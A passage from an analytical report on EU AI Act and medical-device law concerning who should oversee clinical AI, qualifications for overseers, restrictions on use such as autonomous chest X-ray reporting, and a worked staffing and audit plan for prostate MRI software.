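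VDE's *Obligations for deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an overview from a German technology association, describes the competence that Article 26(2) requires of overseers as competence "according to Art. 4". VDE published it in February, before Article 4 was amended. If Article 4 did define overseers' competence, the amendment would have lowered the standard for them too, and a hospital could appoint someone who had taken a course and learned nothing from it.

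The wording doesn't support linking Article 26(2) to Article 4. Article 26(2) doesn't mention Article 4, and it requires overseers to have the necessary competence, while Article 4 requires only efforts to develop literacy. The sentence about not guaranteeing a level of literacy applies to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4. Article 4 also doesn't cover authority or support. The legislators softened Article 4 partly to help smaller organisations but left Article 26(2) unchanged.

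The difference also makes practical sense. A hospital with 3,000 employees can't guarantee that all of them understand AI, but it can choose thirty overseers and leave out anyone who can't do the job.

The Commission already treated the two duties as separate under the old text. Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025) reports the Commission's view that organisations with high-risk systems must in any event comply with Article 26 by training staff to handle the system and ensure oversight. The think tank interface reaches the same conclusion about the softened version and adds that organisations can still be liable for incidents linked to untrained staff.

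Until August 2028, however, only Article 4 of the two duties applies to AI in medical devices. It also covers software that a hospital builds for itself, which normally falls outside Article 26. But Article 4 isn't among the few provisions that apply to high-risk systems in Section B products. If lawmakers move medical devices to Section B without adding Article 4 to those provisions, hospitals will have neither a literacy duty nor an oversight duty under the Act for their high-risk devices.

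### The medical physics expert

EU health law already regulates a technical specialist who works beside the responsible clinician. *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) sets safety standards for ionising radiation, such as X-rays. A practitioner, usually a doctor, must take clinical responsibility for every medical exposure. A medical physics expert advises on the equipment, contributes to quality assurance, tests new machines before use, analyses accidents and helps train the practitioners.

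The expert's involvement depends on the risk. The expert must be closely involved in most radiotherapy, and involved in high-dose diagnostic work, which can include CT. For most other procedures, the expert only needs to be available for advice as appropriate. Oversight of medical AI could follow the same pattern. An analyst might work closely with the team that uses an autonomous X-ray reader, but only advise the users of software that measures bone length.

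The rules on equipment would also work well for AI. Hospitals must test a machine's performance regularly, and again after any maintenance that could affect it. Similarly, they would test AI after each software update and each change of scanner. The Directive also uses diagnostic reference levels, which are typical doses for standard examinations. If a hospital consistently exceeds them, it must review its practice and correct the problem without undue delay. A hospital could set a similar reference level for the lung software's false marks. The physicist in the original example could then have cited a rule when the rate doubled.

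An AI reference level would need a lower limit as well as an upper one, because a sudden fall in the number of marks might mean that the software has started to miss tumours. It would also be less reliable than a dose limit, because a physicist can measure a dose on the day, while a missed cancer may take years to appear.

The medical physics expert role has other limits as a model. The law gives these experts tasks in radiation physics, so a hospital that wants them to monitor AI has to add that task and train them for it. A ward that uses sepsis software may have no physicist, because the software emits no radiation. The Directive also does not fix a single qualification for the whole EU. Member states set the requirements for recognising these experts and must ensure that their expertise continues.

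The expert's tasks include advice and surveillance, but the Directive does not give the expert a personal power to take a machine out of service. It provides better support for the radiation protection officer, who supervises radiation safety in the workplace. The employer must give this officer the means to do the job, and the officer reports directly to the organisation that runs the practice. A similar rule for AI would have let the physicist in the lung example report directly to management.

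### The person responsible for regulatory compliance

Medical device law is more specific about qualifications. Article 15 of the MDR, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. This person needs a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science, plus at least one year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices. Someone without the degree can qualify with four years of such experience.

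A lawyer with a year's experience who cannot read a scan could therefore hold this post at the company that makes the lung software. This is reasonable because the job is to ensure that the company checks its devices before release, keeps its documents up to date, monitors products after sale and reports incidents. But that qualification would be nearly useless for an overseer who has to spot a wrong output before it harms a patient.

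Other parts of Article 15 would suit AI oversight better. If several people share the job, the manufacturer must set out in writing what each is responsible for. The company must also not disadvantage anyone for doing the job properly. Article 26 of the AI Act has no such protection, so an analyst who suspends a popular system on good evidence but turns out to be wrong has to rely on general employment law and their manager's goodwill.

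| | Medical physics expert | Person responsible for regulatory compliance | Overseer under Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for | Hospital or practice | Manufacturer | Hospital or practice |
| Qualification | Set by each member state | Degree and one year's experience, or four years' experience | "Necessary" competence and training |
| Amount of involvement | Depends on the radiation risk | Continuous | Not specified |
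| Protection from disadvantage | Not in Article 83, which defines the role | Yes | Not in Article 26 |

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform device law would remove the fixed qualifications, according to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that it would also relax the rule that small firms must have such a person continuously available. It would be awkward to introduce fixed qualifications for hospitals when the EU proposes to drop them for manufacturers. But the proposal keeps the role itself, and a named person with a defined job is the more useful part of the precedent for AI.

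### A title, a certificate or a test

Guidance on AI oversight could set the bar by professional title, by a certificate for each device, or by a tested standard of performance.

| Way of setting the bar | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Professional title | Years of general training, and a professional body that can hold the person to account | No proof of skill with this system |
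| Certificate for each device | Knowledge of the product's purpose, limits and known faults | Work that grows with every device and update |
| Tested performance | The ability to catch errors in a realistic test | Expensive to design and run |

A professional title is the easiest requirement to check, because professional registers already exist. Requiring one makes sense for case-level oversight, where the overseer has to be able to diagnose the patient without help. But a title doesn't ensure that a person can resist a wrong output, since wrong suggestions misled even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. A title is harder to require of analysts, because they come from physics, statistics, nursing and IT.

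A certificate for each device fits the Act's wording better, since competence has to match the system. But if 20 radiologists each need two hours of training on 15 systems, the training takes 600 hours, not counting retraining after updates. The manufacturer would be the obvious body to run the course, but it has a commercial interest in letting people pass and in playing down its product's faults. A hospital could reduce that problem by adding examples of mistakes from its own records to the course.

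*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts two approaches to testing compliance, one of which is a checklist. Job titles and certificates are easy to check this way. An auditor might also confirm that someone has told the overseer about automation bias, that the overseer has had adequate training, and that the system has a stop button. This is quick, but an overseer could satisfy every item and still miss the system's errors. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, since it could also include particular skills or a maximum length for an oversight shift.

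The other approach is to test overseers empirically. They work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining an output, to see which helps overseers more. Such tests measure what the Act is meant to achieve, but they require expertise in psychology and experimental methods that few hospitals have. Results from one setting may not hold in another, and nobody knows how often to repeat the tests after updates or staff changes.

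The table shows why a good test takes so long. It gives the probability, calculated with the binomial distribution, that people of different ability would pass if they had to catch at least 80% of the planted errors.

| Share of errors the person catches in the long run | 10 planted errors (pass mark 8) | 20 planted errors (pass mark 16) | 50 planted errors (pass mark 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% pass | 5% pass | 0.2% pass |
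| 70% | 38% pass | 24% pass | 8% pass |
| 90% | 93% pass | 96% pass | 99% pass |

If the test contains 10 errors, more than a third of overseers who catch only 70% of errors would pass by luck. With 50 errors, few would. But if one case in five contains an error and each case takes three minutes, the test takes 12.5 hours with 50 errors and 2.5 hours with 10. Most overseers also see errors far less often than one case in five at work, so they would probably be more alert during the test.

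A test also has to include correct outputs and count how many the overseer rejects, because otherwise a doctor who rejected every output would get full marks.

Testing an analyst on simulated figures could be quicker, since an examiner could get through twenty years of monthly charts, ten of them with a hidden fault, in an afternoon. But the test wouldn't show whether the analyst still looks at the chart every month when nothing has happened for two years.

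*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests combining the approaches, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear answer. For medical AI, a sensible version would require a suitable profession for case-level oversight, a short briefing on each device for everyone, and performance tests where an undetected error could kill. Medical societies could maintain shared test cases so that hospitals wouldn't have to write their own, though the societies would have to replace the cases before people memorised them.

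Whoever sets a standard should do so before anything goes wrong. According to the paper, without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify its choice afterwards as the best possible one. But even a good test measures only competence. A doctor who catches 19 of 20 errors when tested in a quiet room may still lack the time or authority to reject an output on a busy ward.

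### Would qualifications exclude small hospitals?

Requiring formal qualifications would be hardest on small hospitals, which may have no medical physicist or data analyst and little money to hire one. If the rules are too demanding, these hospitals might give up useful software, and their patients would lose the benefit. Uncertainty about what the law requires can have the same effect, because small organisations often have no compliance department to work it out.

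Patients in small hospitals need protection from a faulty system just as much as patients in large ones. But they could be worse off with no software at all than with software that an amateur oversees, depending on how good the software is and how much harm its faults could do.

The law can require expertise without requiring each hospital to employ the expert. Article 15 MDR already lets small manufacturers use an outside expert, as long as that person is permanently and continuously available. Article 26(2) of the AI Act doesn't require overseers to be employees. If monitoring one system took six hours a month, a hospital with three systems would need 18 hours, and a full-time analyst working 140 hours a month could cover seven such hospitals.

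Small hospitals would also get better statistics by sharing an analyst who pools their figures. If the lung software normally makes two false marks a week at one hospital, it will make four or more by chance in about one week out of seven. A rise from 14 to 28 in a week across seven such hospitals would almost never happen by chance. Pooling wouldn't help as much with a problem caused by a new scanner at one hospital, because that hospital would need about seven weeks to collect the same evidence by itself.

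The rules could also allow more than one route to qualification. Article 15 accepts experience instead of a degree, and a performance test could similarly qualify an experienced nurse or technician with no formal training in data science. This would make more people eligible to be overseers without lowering the standard, provided that everyone took the same test.

Hospitals that share an analyst would each still need a clinician who can reject an output in time and a manager who can suspend the software when the analyst calls.

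## When should use be restricted to people or sites with the right expertise?

Restricting use goes further than setting qualifications for overseers, because it bars a hospital that lacks the right people from using the system at all. Restrictions can come from the manufacturer, national law or the hospital's own policy.

### How instructions for use restrict a device

Annex I of the MDR requires the manufacturer to specify the device's purpose, patients and intended users in the instructions for use. It must also state any special facilities, training or qualifications users need. The manufacturer could therefore limit the lung software to radiologists, or to hospitals that can reach a medical physicist within an hour.

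Article 13 of the AI Act adds information that helps a hospital judge whether it can use the system safely. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, this includes the expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it, the input data the system needs and the oversight measures. The article's list doesn't mention users' qualifications, so the MDR is the clearer basis for restricting use by profession. Fimea, the Finnish Medicines Agency, describes the duties under the two laws as complementary.

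Some manufacturers define their users more strictly than others. In the Royal College of Radiologists' product register, the entry for the chest X-ray software *Annalise Enterprise CXR* limits its use to clinicians who interpret such images "as part of their scope of practice", which could include a specially trained radiographer. The entry for a competing product, *qXR*, names "certified radiologists or other licensed medical practitioner", which would seem to include a dermatologist who has not read a chest X-ray since medical school.

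A company can sell to more customers if it describes the intended use broadly, but a narrow description makes it easier to blame the user when something goes wrong. Advertising can undermine a restriction, just as it can a disclaimer. For example, a brochure that shows a family doctor using the lung software alone would contradict a manual that limits it to radiologists.

### When a hospital changes the use

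Suppose the manufacturer allows the lung software only as a second reader, so a radiologist must read each scan before seeing the software's marks. A busy department instead has its radiologists open only the scans that the software has marked. Once the Act's rules apply, the hospital would be breaching its duty to follow the manufacturer's instructions, and it might also become the provider under the Act.

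Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a system that was not high-risk a purpose that makes it so. The lung software was high-risk from the start, so the department's case depends on whether it made a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

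The department changed the system's purpose but none of its code, so it could argue that it misused the system without changing it. An authority could reply that the definition explicitly covers a modified purpose, and that hospitals could otherwise avoid Article 25 by leaving the code unchanged. The authority's case would be stronger if the hospital had also configured the software to file unmarked scans as normal. No court has ruled on this, because Article 25 does not yet apply to medical devices. However, Article 16 of the MDR already places the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes a device's intended purpose.

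As the provider, the hospital would need technical documentation, a quality management system and an assessment by a notified body, which few hospitals could manage. The original company would have to hand over documents and explain the software's known failures. It would be exempt if it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one, but read literally, that exception doesn't cover a company whose system was already high-risk.

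### National rules on who may operate a device

Article 26(3) leaves hospitals' other duties under national law in place, and those duties will matter more if lawmakers move medical devices out of the AI Act's high-risk rules.

Germany's ordinance for operators of medical devices does more than require trained users. The older version reproduced by Jade Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, also allowed people to operate devices only for their intended purpose. A new version took effect on 20 February 2025. Kompetenzzentrum Hygiene und Medizinprodukte's *Übersicht der neuen Medizinprodukte-Betreiberverordnung (MPBetreibV)* (2025) explains what it changed for software:

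- Users need fresh instruction after any update that changes how they handle the software more than slightly.
- Since August 2025, hospitals may operate software in MDR classes IIb and III only after the manufacturer, or someone it has authorised, has checked the installation and instructed a person appointed by the hospital. The manufacturer can do both remotely.
- Hospitals must have the security of this software checked at least every two years.

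The authorities of the federal states enforce the ordinance, so the restriction doesn't depend only on the manufacturer and the hospital. But the ordinance has gaps. It defines a user as someone who uses a device on a patient, which probably leaves out a physicist who studies monthly figures. And if an update makes the software miss more small tumours but doesn't change the screen or how the software is handled, the hospital might not have to instruct anyone again.

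The new version also dropped a provision on using certificates to prove the special qualifications that the ordinance requires for work such as maintenance. Kompetenzzentrum Hygiene und Medizinprodukte reports that the provision was unworkable because the necessary administrative arrangements did not exist. A rule requiring certificates for AI would have the same problem unless someone first set up a body to issue and check them.

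### Four kinds of restriction

A restriction can apply to the user's profession, the user's training, the site or the task.

| Restriction | Example | How to enforce it | How people could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | Only doctors who report chest scans | Personal log-ins linked to the staff register | Sharing a log-in, or having a senior sign a junior's reading |
| Training | Only staff instructed on the current version | Accounts that lapse after a major update | Clicking through the course without reading it |
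| Site | Only hospitals that can reach an analyst within an hour | Licences for named sites and scanners, and unannounced test calls | Listing a phone number that nobody answers, or sending in images from another site |
| Task | Second reader only | Software that hides its marks until the first report is saved | Saving an empty report to see the marks |

Restrictions by profession and by training share the weaknesses of titles and certificates, since neither proves that a user will catch the software's errors.

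A hospital may meet a site restriction when it buys the system but fail to meet it a year later if its only physicist resigns. The manufacturer or the authority would therefore need to check regularly that the hospital still meets the restriction.

Restricting the task can protect the radiologist's independent judgement, and audits can detect some evasion. An auditor can see from the log if a radiologist who normally needs six minutes for a scan saves the first report after five seconds. The auditor can also check how often radiologists change their first report after seeing the software's marks, although they may do so because the software found something real.

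*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* describes a stricter design, in which software checked X-rays only after radiologists had finished their reports. Among 25,104 X-rays from two hospitals, the software flagged 5,289 apparent disagreements between image and report. A radiologist from the vendor's service reduced these to 47, and the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 as clinically relevant misses, including 25 lung nodules. The software could not have influenced the original reports, but someone had to review about 150 disagreements for every confirmed miss. Restricting software to second reading is therefore useful only if staff have time to review what it flags.

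### An eye test without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina and determines whether a patient needs referral. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* for the EU allows "health care providers" to use it and doesn't require an eye specialist.

The restrictions concern patients and images instead. Digital Diagnostics excludes people with blurred vision, floaters, persistent vision loss or earlier retinal treatment, and warns that the system can't detect other eye diseases. If the system gives no result, the clinic must refer the patient. In the United States, where the product is now called LumineticsCore, the company also limits it to images from one camera model. In *LumineticsCore*, the company describes a trained operator taking two photographs of each eye, with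 no specialist reviewing the result.

The right expertise at the clinic is therefore the ability to take a clear photograph, ask about symptoms and send the patient to the right place, none of which requires a specialist in eye disease. Medical Device Network reports a similar approach for LuxIA, a class IIb system for the same disease, whose users include general practitioners and other trained healthcare professionals.

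*IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports a trial at ten primary care practices in which the system correctly identified 173 of 198 people with the disease it screens for and correctly cleared 90% of those without it. A clinic where nobody can read retinal photographs would be unlikely to notice cases like the 25 the system missed. Such a clinic needs outside help with system-level oversight, for instance from an eye hospital that re-reads some of the clinic's photographs.

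### X-ray reports without a radiologist

According to beudamed, a website that presents data on devices registered in the EU, ChestLink writes the report on an X-ray itself if it is confident that the image shows nothing requiring action. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist. ChestLink is CE-marked, which means its manufacturer declares that it meets EU law. The Lithuanian company Oxipit developed it, and Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

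According to the site, the instructions for the same company's *ChestEye* require a trained radiologist to approve the final report. The other device works without a radiologist at that step, though both analyse chest X-rays and are in class IIb.

ChestLink's safety depends partly on the patients. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of testing it on X-rays from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Radiologists classed 1,100 of the X-rays as abnormal and 429 as normal. ChestLink cleared 120 of the normal ones and 10 of the abnormal ones. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* gives the benefit as 7.8% of all exams, which is the 120 normal X-rays that ChestLink cleared.

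The software therefore missed fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays, but nearly 8% of the X-rays it cleared were abnormal, because most patients in these hospitals had abnormal X-rays. Some of the missed abnormalities may have been harmless. The table applies the same error rates to healthier groups, in which 1% to 20% of X-rays are abnormal, the range Vasilev and colleagues give for chest X-rays in general.

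| Share of X-rays that are abnormal | Cleared per 10,000 | Abnormal among those cleared | Share of cleared X-rays that are abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (Copenhagen) | 850 | 65 | 7.7% |
| 20% | About 2,260 | 18 | 0.8% |
| 1% | About 2,770 | 1 | 0.03% |

This supports restricting autonomous reporting to sites with mostly healthy patients, such as those offering routine check-ups. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* reports that a clinic in Kaunas uses ChestLink for check-ups of employees and drivers. But not every product is safe to use even when most patients are healthy. In the review's studies of general populations, one system missed about 0.1% of abnormal X-rays and another missed a third.

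A site can also qualify in stages. Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* describes testing ChestLink on the site's old X-rays, then having staff check its preliminary reports before it reports alone. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* says the product "suits" sites that already use a semi-autonomous workflow. This is advice to customers, but healthcare guidance could make it a condition of use.

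Once the software reports alone, the hospital can no longer routinely compare the software's reports with a radiologist's. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest having radiologists re-read a random selection of the cleared X-rays. This works poorly when errors are rare. The Kaunas clinic takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year. If 1% were abnormal and the Copenhagen error rates applied, ChestLink would clear about 30,500, including 10 it should not have cleared. Radiologists re-reading 5% of the cleared X-rays would check about 1,500 a year and find one error every two years. If the error rate doubled, they would find one a year, too few to show that the rate had risen.

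The clinic could learn more by running 200 X-rays with known abnormalities through the software after each update. The software would miss about 2 at the Copenhagen rate, and about 10 if its sensitivity had fallen to 95%. Old images wouldn't reveal a problem caused by a new X-ray machine, so someone would also have to compare how many X-rays the software clears from each machine. Access to a person who can do this work is probably the most important condition for a site that uses an autonomous system.

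### Does the AI Act forbid autonomous medical devices?

Ungureanu, Matei and Malita (2025), in *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, write that the Act "does not accept the autonomous activity of AI systems used in medicine" and that such systems must work under close and permanent human supervision. They also write that there is no evidence of fully automated systems in radiology, but ChestLink, which reports some chest X-rays autonomously, had been on sale since 2022.

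Article 14(3) of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to match the system's "level of autonomy", which would make little sense if the Act allowed only systems with a human approving every output. The Act also defines AI systems as operating with "varying levels of autonomy". Its rule that two people must verify a biometric identification has no counterpart for medical devices.

The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as Ungureanu and colleagues say, but they treat this as requiring a radiologist's permanent involvement. They also contradict themselves by writing that radiologists must oversee every level of automation except total automation. The Act doesn't make that exception, so a fully autonomous device still needs people who can monitor it, disregard its output and stop it.

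The phrase "in any particular situation" in Article 14(4)(d) is still the best argument for their view. Either delaying the reports or letting the referring doctor ask for a radiologist would answer that argument. Nash and colleagues include the second option in their proposed workflow. An autonomous system that allowed neither might well breach the Act.

Other laws can prohibit uses that the AI Act permits. Nash and colleagues explain that UK radiation rules require a human operator to sign the final report, so autonomous reporting is illegal there even though ChestLink has a CE mark. The EU's radiation directive makes a practitioner responsible for the clinical evaluation of each exposure. A member state's law implementing the directive could restrict ChestLink more than the AI Act does, depending on how it is written.

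### When a restriction costs more than it saves

Requiring scarce expertise can keep AI from the patients with the least access to specialists. According to Nash and colleagues, the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. In Digital Diagnostics' *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore formerly known as IDx-DR*, a family doctor who helped lead the American trial says getting patients to have annual eye exams has always been a challenge.

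Much depends on what happens after the test, as an example with partly invented figures shows. Suppose a rural clinic has 1,000 patients with diabetes, of whom 240 have retinopathy that needs referral, and the nearest eye specialist is two hours away. If the clinic sends everyone to the specialist but only 60% go, and the specialist finds 95% of the cases among them, about 137 people get a diagnosis. If the clinic instead tests everyone on site with IDx-DR, it would find about 209 cases at the 87% sensitivity measured in the IDx-DR trial.

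But those 209 people still have to see the specialist for treatment. If only 60% of them went, 125 would arrive, fewer than without the software. If a positive result persuaded 90% to go, 188 would arrive. The specialist would also examine far fewer healthy people, since the clinic would refer about 285 patients, including false alarms, instead of 1,000. So the software helps only if a positive result makes people more likely to travel, which seems plausible but needs checking at each clinic.

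Supporters of strict rules can reply that errors are most dangerous where nobody can notice them, and that cheap software might become an excuse not to train or hire specialists, leaving rural patients with a machine while city patients see a doctor. In a survey cited by Nash and colleagues, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI, so few patients may want a regulator to make an exception for them.

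Still, these are reasons to require access to expertise, which a shared analyst can provide remotely. For IDx-DR, a rule could require a trained camera operator, a hospital that has agreed to take referrals, and an analyst who monitors the clinic's results and can have the system switched off. This would be better than allowing only eye specialists to use the system, which would defeat its purpose. A clinic that can't arrange all three should not use it, because patients with positive results would have nowhere to go and nobody would know if the software began to miss cases.

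## How would a hospital assign oversight of one system?

The prostate software that Shojaei and colleagues study is a good test of any oversight plan because it completes some diagnoses without a radiologist. Their study is a legal analysis with no patient data. A hospital that bought such a system would have to name the staff and set the hours and limits itself, so the staffing figures in this example are invented.

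### The software and its pathway

A man usually has this scan because a blood test found a raised level of PSA, a protein that can increase with prostate cancer but also with harmless conditions. The software combines two kinds of MRI image with clinical information about the patient. It looks for clinically significant cancer, which roughly means cancer aggressive enough to need treatment, and sorts the scans into three groups:

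- high-confidence negatives, where the software's output becomes the final diagnosis;
- low-confidence negatives, which go to a radiologist;
- likely cancers, which also go to a radiologist.

Shojaei and colleagues place the system in class III, the highest-risk class of medical device. They use an algorithm from an international research competition as their model.

*Simulating workload reduction with an AI-based prostate cancer detection pathway* (Fransen, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach on 1,612 past scans from three hospitals. Fifteen versions of one model scored each scan, and if their scores differed too much, the scan went to a radiologist. The AI could have handled 20% of scans alone at one hospital and 10% at another without finding fewer cancers, but only if the hospitals accepted a loss of up to 10 percentage points in specificity, which means more needless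 biopsies. There was no significant gain at the third hospital, or at any of the three when the limit was 5 points.

Shojaei and colleagues want overseers to understand the AI system and the prostate MRI workflow so they can interpret the system's outputs and know when to override them. For example, if the image is poor or the output doesn't fit the scan, the user should send the case to a radiologist and record why. Shojaei and colleagues reject having an expert review every case because this would defeat the purpose of the software. They also warn that handing oversight to less experienced staff may only move the work and create new risks.

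### From the instructions to a list of tasks

Suppose the hospital does 2,000 prostate scans a year on two scanners, and the software rules out 600 (30%) of them. That share is generous, since Fransen and colleagues found 20% at best, and Shojaei and colleagues cite an estimate of 12.5%.

The hospital starts with the instructions for use. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must cover maintenance and logging as well as accuracy and oversight measures. A radiologist and an MRI physicist should read them together, because each will notice different omissions. They need to know:

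- which scanners the manufacturer tested;
- who can change the confidence threshold;
- whether the logs record each confidence score and the scanner settings;
- whether the hospital can switch off rule-outs for one scanner only.

The make of scanner matters a good deal. The model that Fransen and colleagues tested was trained only on Siemens scans, while one of the three hospitals used only Philips scanners. The best threshold at one hospital was less than half that at the other two. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection* reports a test of a commercially available product on six scanners from two manufacturers. A hospital with a third manufacturer's scanner would learn little from that test about how the product would perform there.

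The two readers then list every task a person has to do and decide whether each requires one patient's scan or figures from many patients. This separates case-level from system-level oversight, and the hospital can assign each task to a named person and a deputy.

| Task | Person (deputy) | Skill | Authority | Extra time a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case level: check the quality of each scan | MRI operator on shift (senior operator) | Recognises artefacts and missing images | Send any scan to a radiologist | 17 hours |
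| Case level: read scans that the software passes on or a colleague questions | Duty prostate radiologist (second radiologist) | At least 400 prostate MRIs read | Overrule any output | None beyond normal reading |
| Case level: compare each rule-out with the patient's PSA and examination | Treating urologist (urologist on call) | Knows when a negative scan doesn't fit the patient | Insist on a radiologist's reading | A few minutes per query |
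| System level: re-read 60 ruled-out scans | Expert radiologist (expert at a partner hospital) | More than 1,000 prostate MRIs read | Recall a patient | 15 hours |
| System level: check the logs for each scanner monthly | MRI physicist (data analyst) | Statistics, and how settings change images | Pause rule-outs on either scanner | 36 hours |
| System level: match rule-outs with later biopsies | Pathology data manager (urology nurse) | Can link the two sets of records | Report a missed cancer straight to the clinical lead | 12 hours |
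| System level: approve updates and restarts, report incidents | Clinical lead for prostate imaging (head of radiology) | Understands the software and the pathway | Stop and restart the whole system | 12 hours |

Shojaei and colleagues suggest much of this division, including the roles for MRI operators, urology and pathology. The operator's check also helps the hospital meet Article 26(4), which requires deployers to make sure that input data suit the system's purpose, to the extent that they control the data. The figures of 400 and 1,000 scans come from European criteria for basic and expert readers, which *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* applied to its participants. It makes sense to require more experience of the person who re-reads scans, because a cancer that the software confidently missed may well be hard to see.

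The deputies need the same log-ins and briefing as the people they replace. Otherwise the plan fails during the first summer holiday.

If a reading takes 15 minutes, the software saves radiologists 150 hours a year. Oversight takes 92 hours, of which radiologists do 27 if the clinical lead is one of them. The hospital gains 58 hours overall, and its radiologists gain 123. But if the software ruled out only 12.5% of scans, it would save about 63 hours, less than the hospital would spend on oversight. The hospital might still want the software because radiologists are scarce, but it should know that it is saving their time partly by using a physicist's.

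### What 60 re-reads can find

Nobody checks a high-confidence negative in the normal course of work, so the audit has to. If a share p of the ruled-out scans hides a cancer and a radiologist re-reads n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Re-reads | If 5% hide a cancer | If 1% hide a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 11% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 95% |

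If the software missed 30 cancers a year (5% of the 600 scans it rules out), the hospital would almost certainly discover this by re-reading 60 scans. If it missed 6, the hospital would have slightly less than an even chance of finding any of them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, radiologists would have to re-read about 300 scans, which would take 75 hours, half the time the software saves.

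The formula is correct only if the re-reader sees every cancer. If the re-reader saw only half of those the software missed, the chance of finding one at the 5% rate would fall from 95% to 78%. Re-readers should therefore not know that the software has cleared the scan. The hospital can mix the 60 scans, unmarked, into the radiologists' ordinary lists. Nash and colleagues propose something similar for chest X-rays, though their concern is that radiologists who see only abnormal images may lose their sense of what normal looks like.

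When a radiologist re-reads a scan and finds it suspicious, the hospital still needs a second opinion, and usually a biopsy, before it counts the case as a missed cancer. At the hospitals in the simulation, radiologists rated between 22% and 46% of the men without significant cancer as suspicious. The proportion should be lower among scans that the software rated with high confidence.

Radiologists also miss some cancers, which is relevant to deciding how many misses are too many. *Long‐Term Observed Risk of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer After Negative mpMRI* (Aloufi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 138 men had a biopsy although a radiologist had read their MRI as negative. Eight of them (5.8%) had significant cancer. *Oncological Safety of MRI-Informed Biopsy Decision-Making in Men With Suspected Prostate Cancer* reports a rate of 4% over three years for men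 with a negative scan and a continuing raised risk, though most men with negative scans never had a biopsy.

So a rate of 5% would be about as good as ordinary human negatives, at least if measured by biopsy. But the scans the software labels high-confidence should be the easy ones, so their rate should be lower. If the audit finds 5% by re-reading alone, the true rate would be higher, because re-reading can't reveal cancers that don't show on MRI. A hospital would do better to aim for 1% and accept that 60 re-reads a year can't prove it has reached that target.

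### The same plan in a small hospital

Even a university hospital can have too few scans. In *Prospective validation of an AI software for detecting clinically significant prostate cancer*, Sunoqrot, Segre and colleagues (2026) planned to recruit 80 men at a university hospital in Trondheim. They estimated that this was about 20% of the hospital's yearly scans, which implies about 400 a year.

At 400 scans, the software would rule out 120 and save 30 hours. A 10% audit would cover 12 of the ruled-out scans. Even if 5% of the ruled-out scans showed a cancer, the audit would have only a 46% chance of finding one, so the hospital would still know very little about the software's error rate. The physicist, the data manager and the clinical lead would need nearly as long as before, so oversight would take about 66 hours, more than the software would save.

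If five such hospitals shared the physicist's and data manager's work, each would spend about 28 hours on oversight, just under the 30 it saved, and the pooled audit would return to 60 scans. This optimistically assumes that checking five hospitals' logs takes no longer than checking one's. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a trial run of shared monitoring on past chest X-rays from two sites. The trial repeatedly checked how often readers agreed with the AI, to detect growing automation bias.

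A small hospital could also use the software only to put urgent scans first, with radiologists still reading every scan. This would save no reading time, but the hospital wouldn't need the audit of rule-outs.

### Limits, and who may stop the software

*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that hospitals make someone responsible for monitoring AI and set "stop rules". It notes that many hospitals use AI without a sustainable way of monitoring it. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), whose team at the Mayo Clinic has put 17 radiology algorithms into use, found few reports of practical experience, so hospitals have little to copy.

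For the audit, the hospital could investigate after one confirmed missed cancer in 60 re-reads and pause rule-outs after two. If the true rate were 5%, it would have an 81% chance of finding two or more. If the rate were 1%, the chance would be only 12%, so needless pauses would be fairly rare. The audit would be slow, however, because at five re-reads a month, finding the first missed cancer would take an average of four months at the 5% rate and 20 months at the 1% rate.

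The logs provide a faster check. The physicist can compare the share of scans the system rules out on each scanner with that scanner's normal level, and look into any difference of more than two standard deviations. A rise is more worrying than a fall, because a fall only means that radiologists read more scans.

The physicist should be able to pause rule-outs without asking anyone. A mistaken one-week pause would send about 12 extra scans to radiologists, or three hours of reading, which is much less serious than missing a cancer. Under the plan, the decision to restart belongs to the clinical lead, who can weigh the physicist's figures against the clinical risk.

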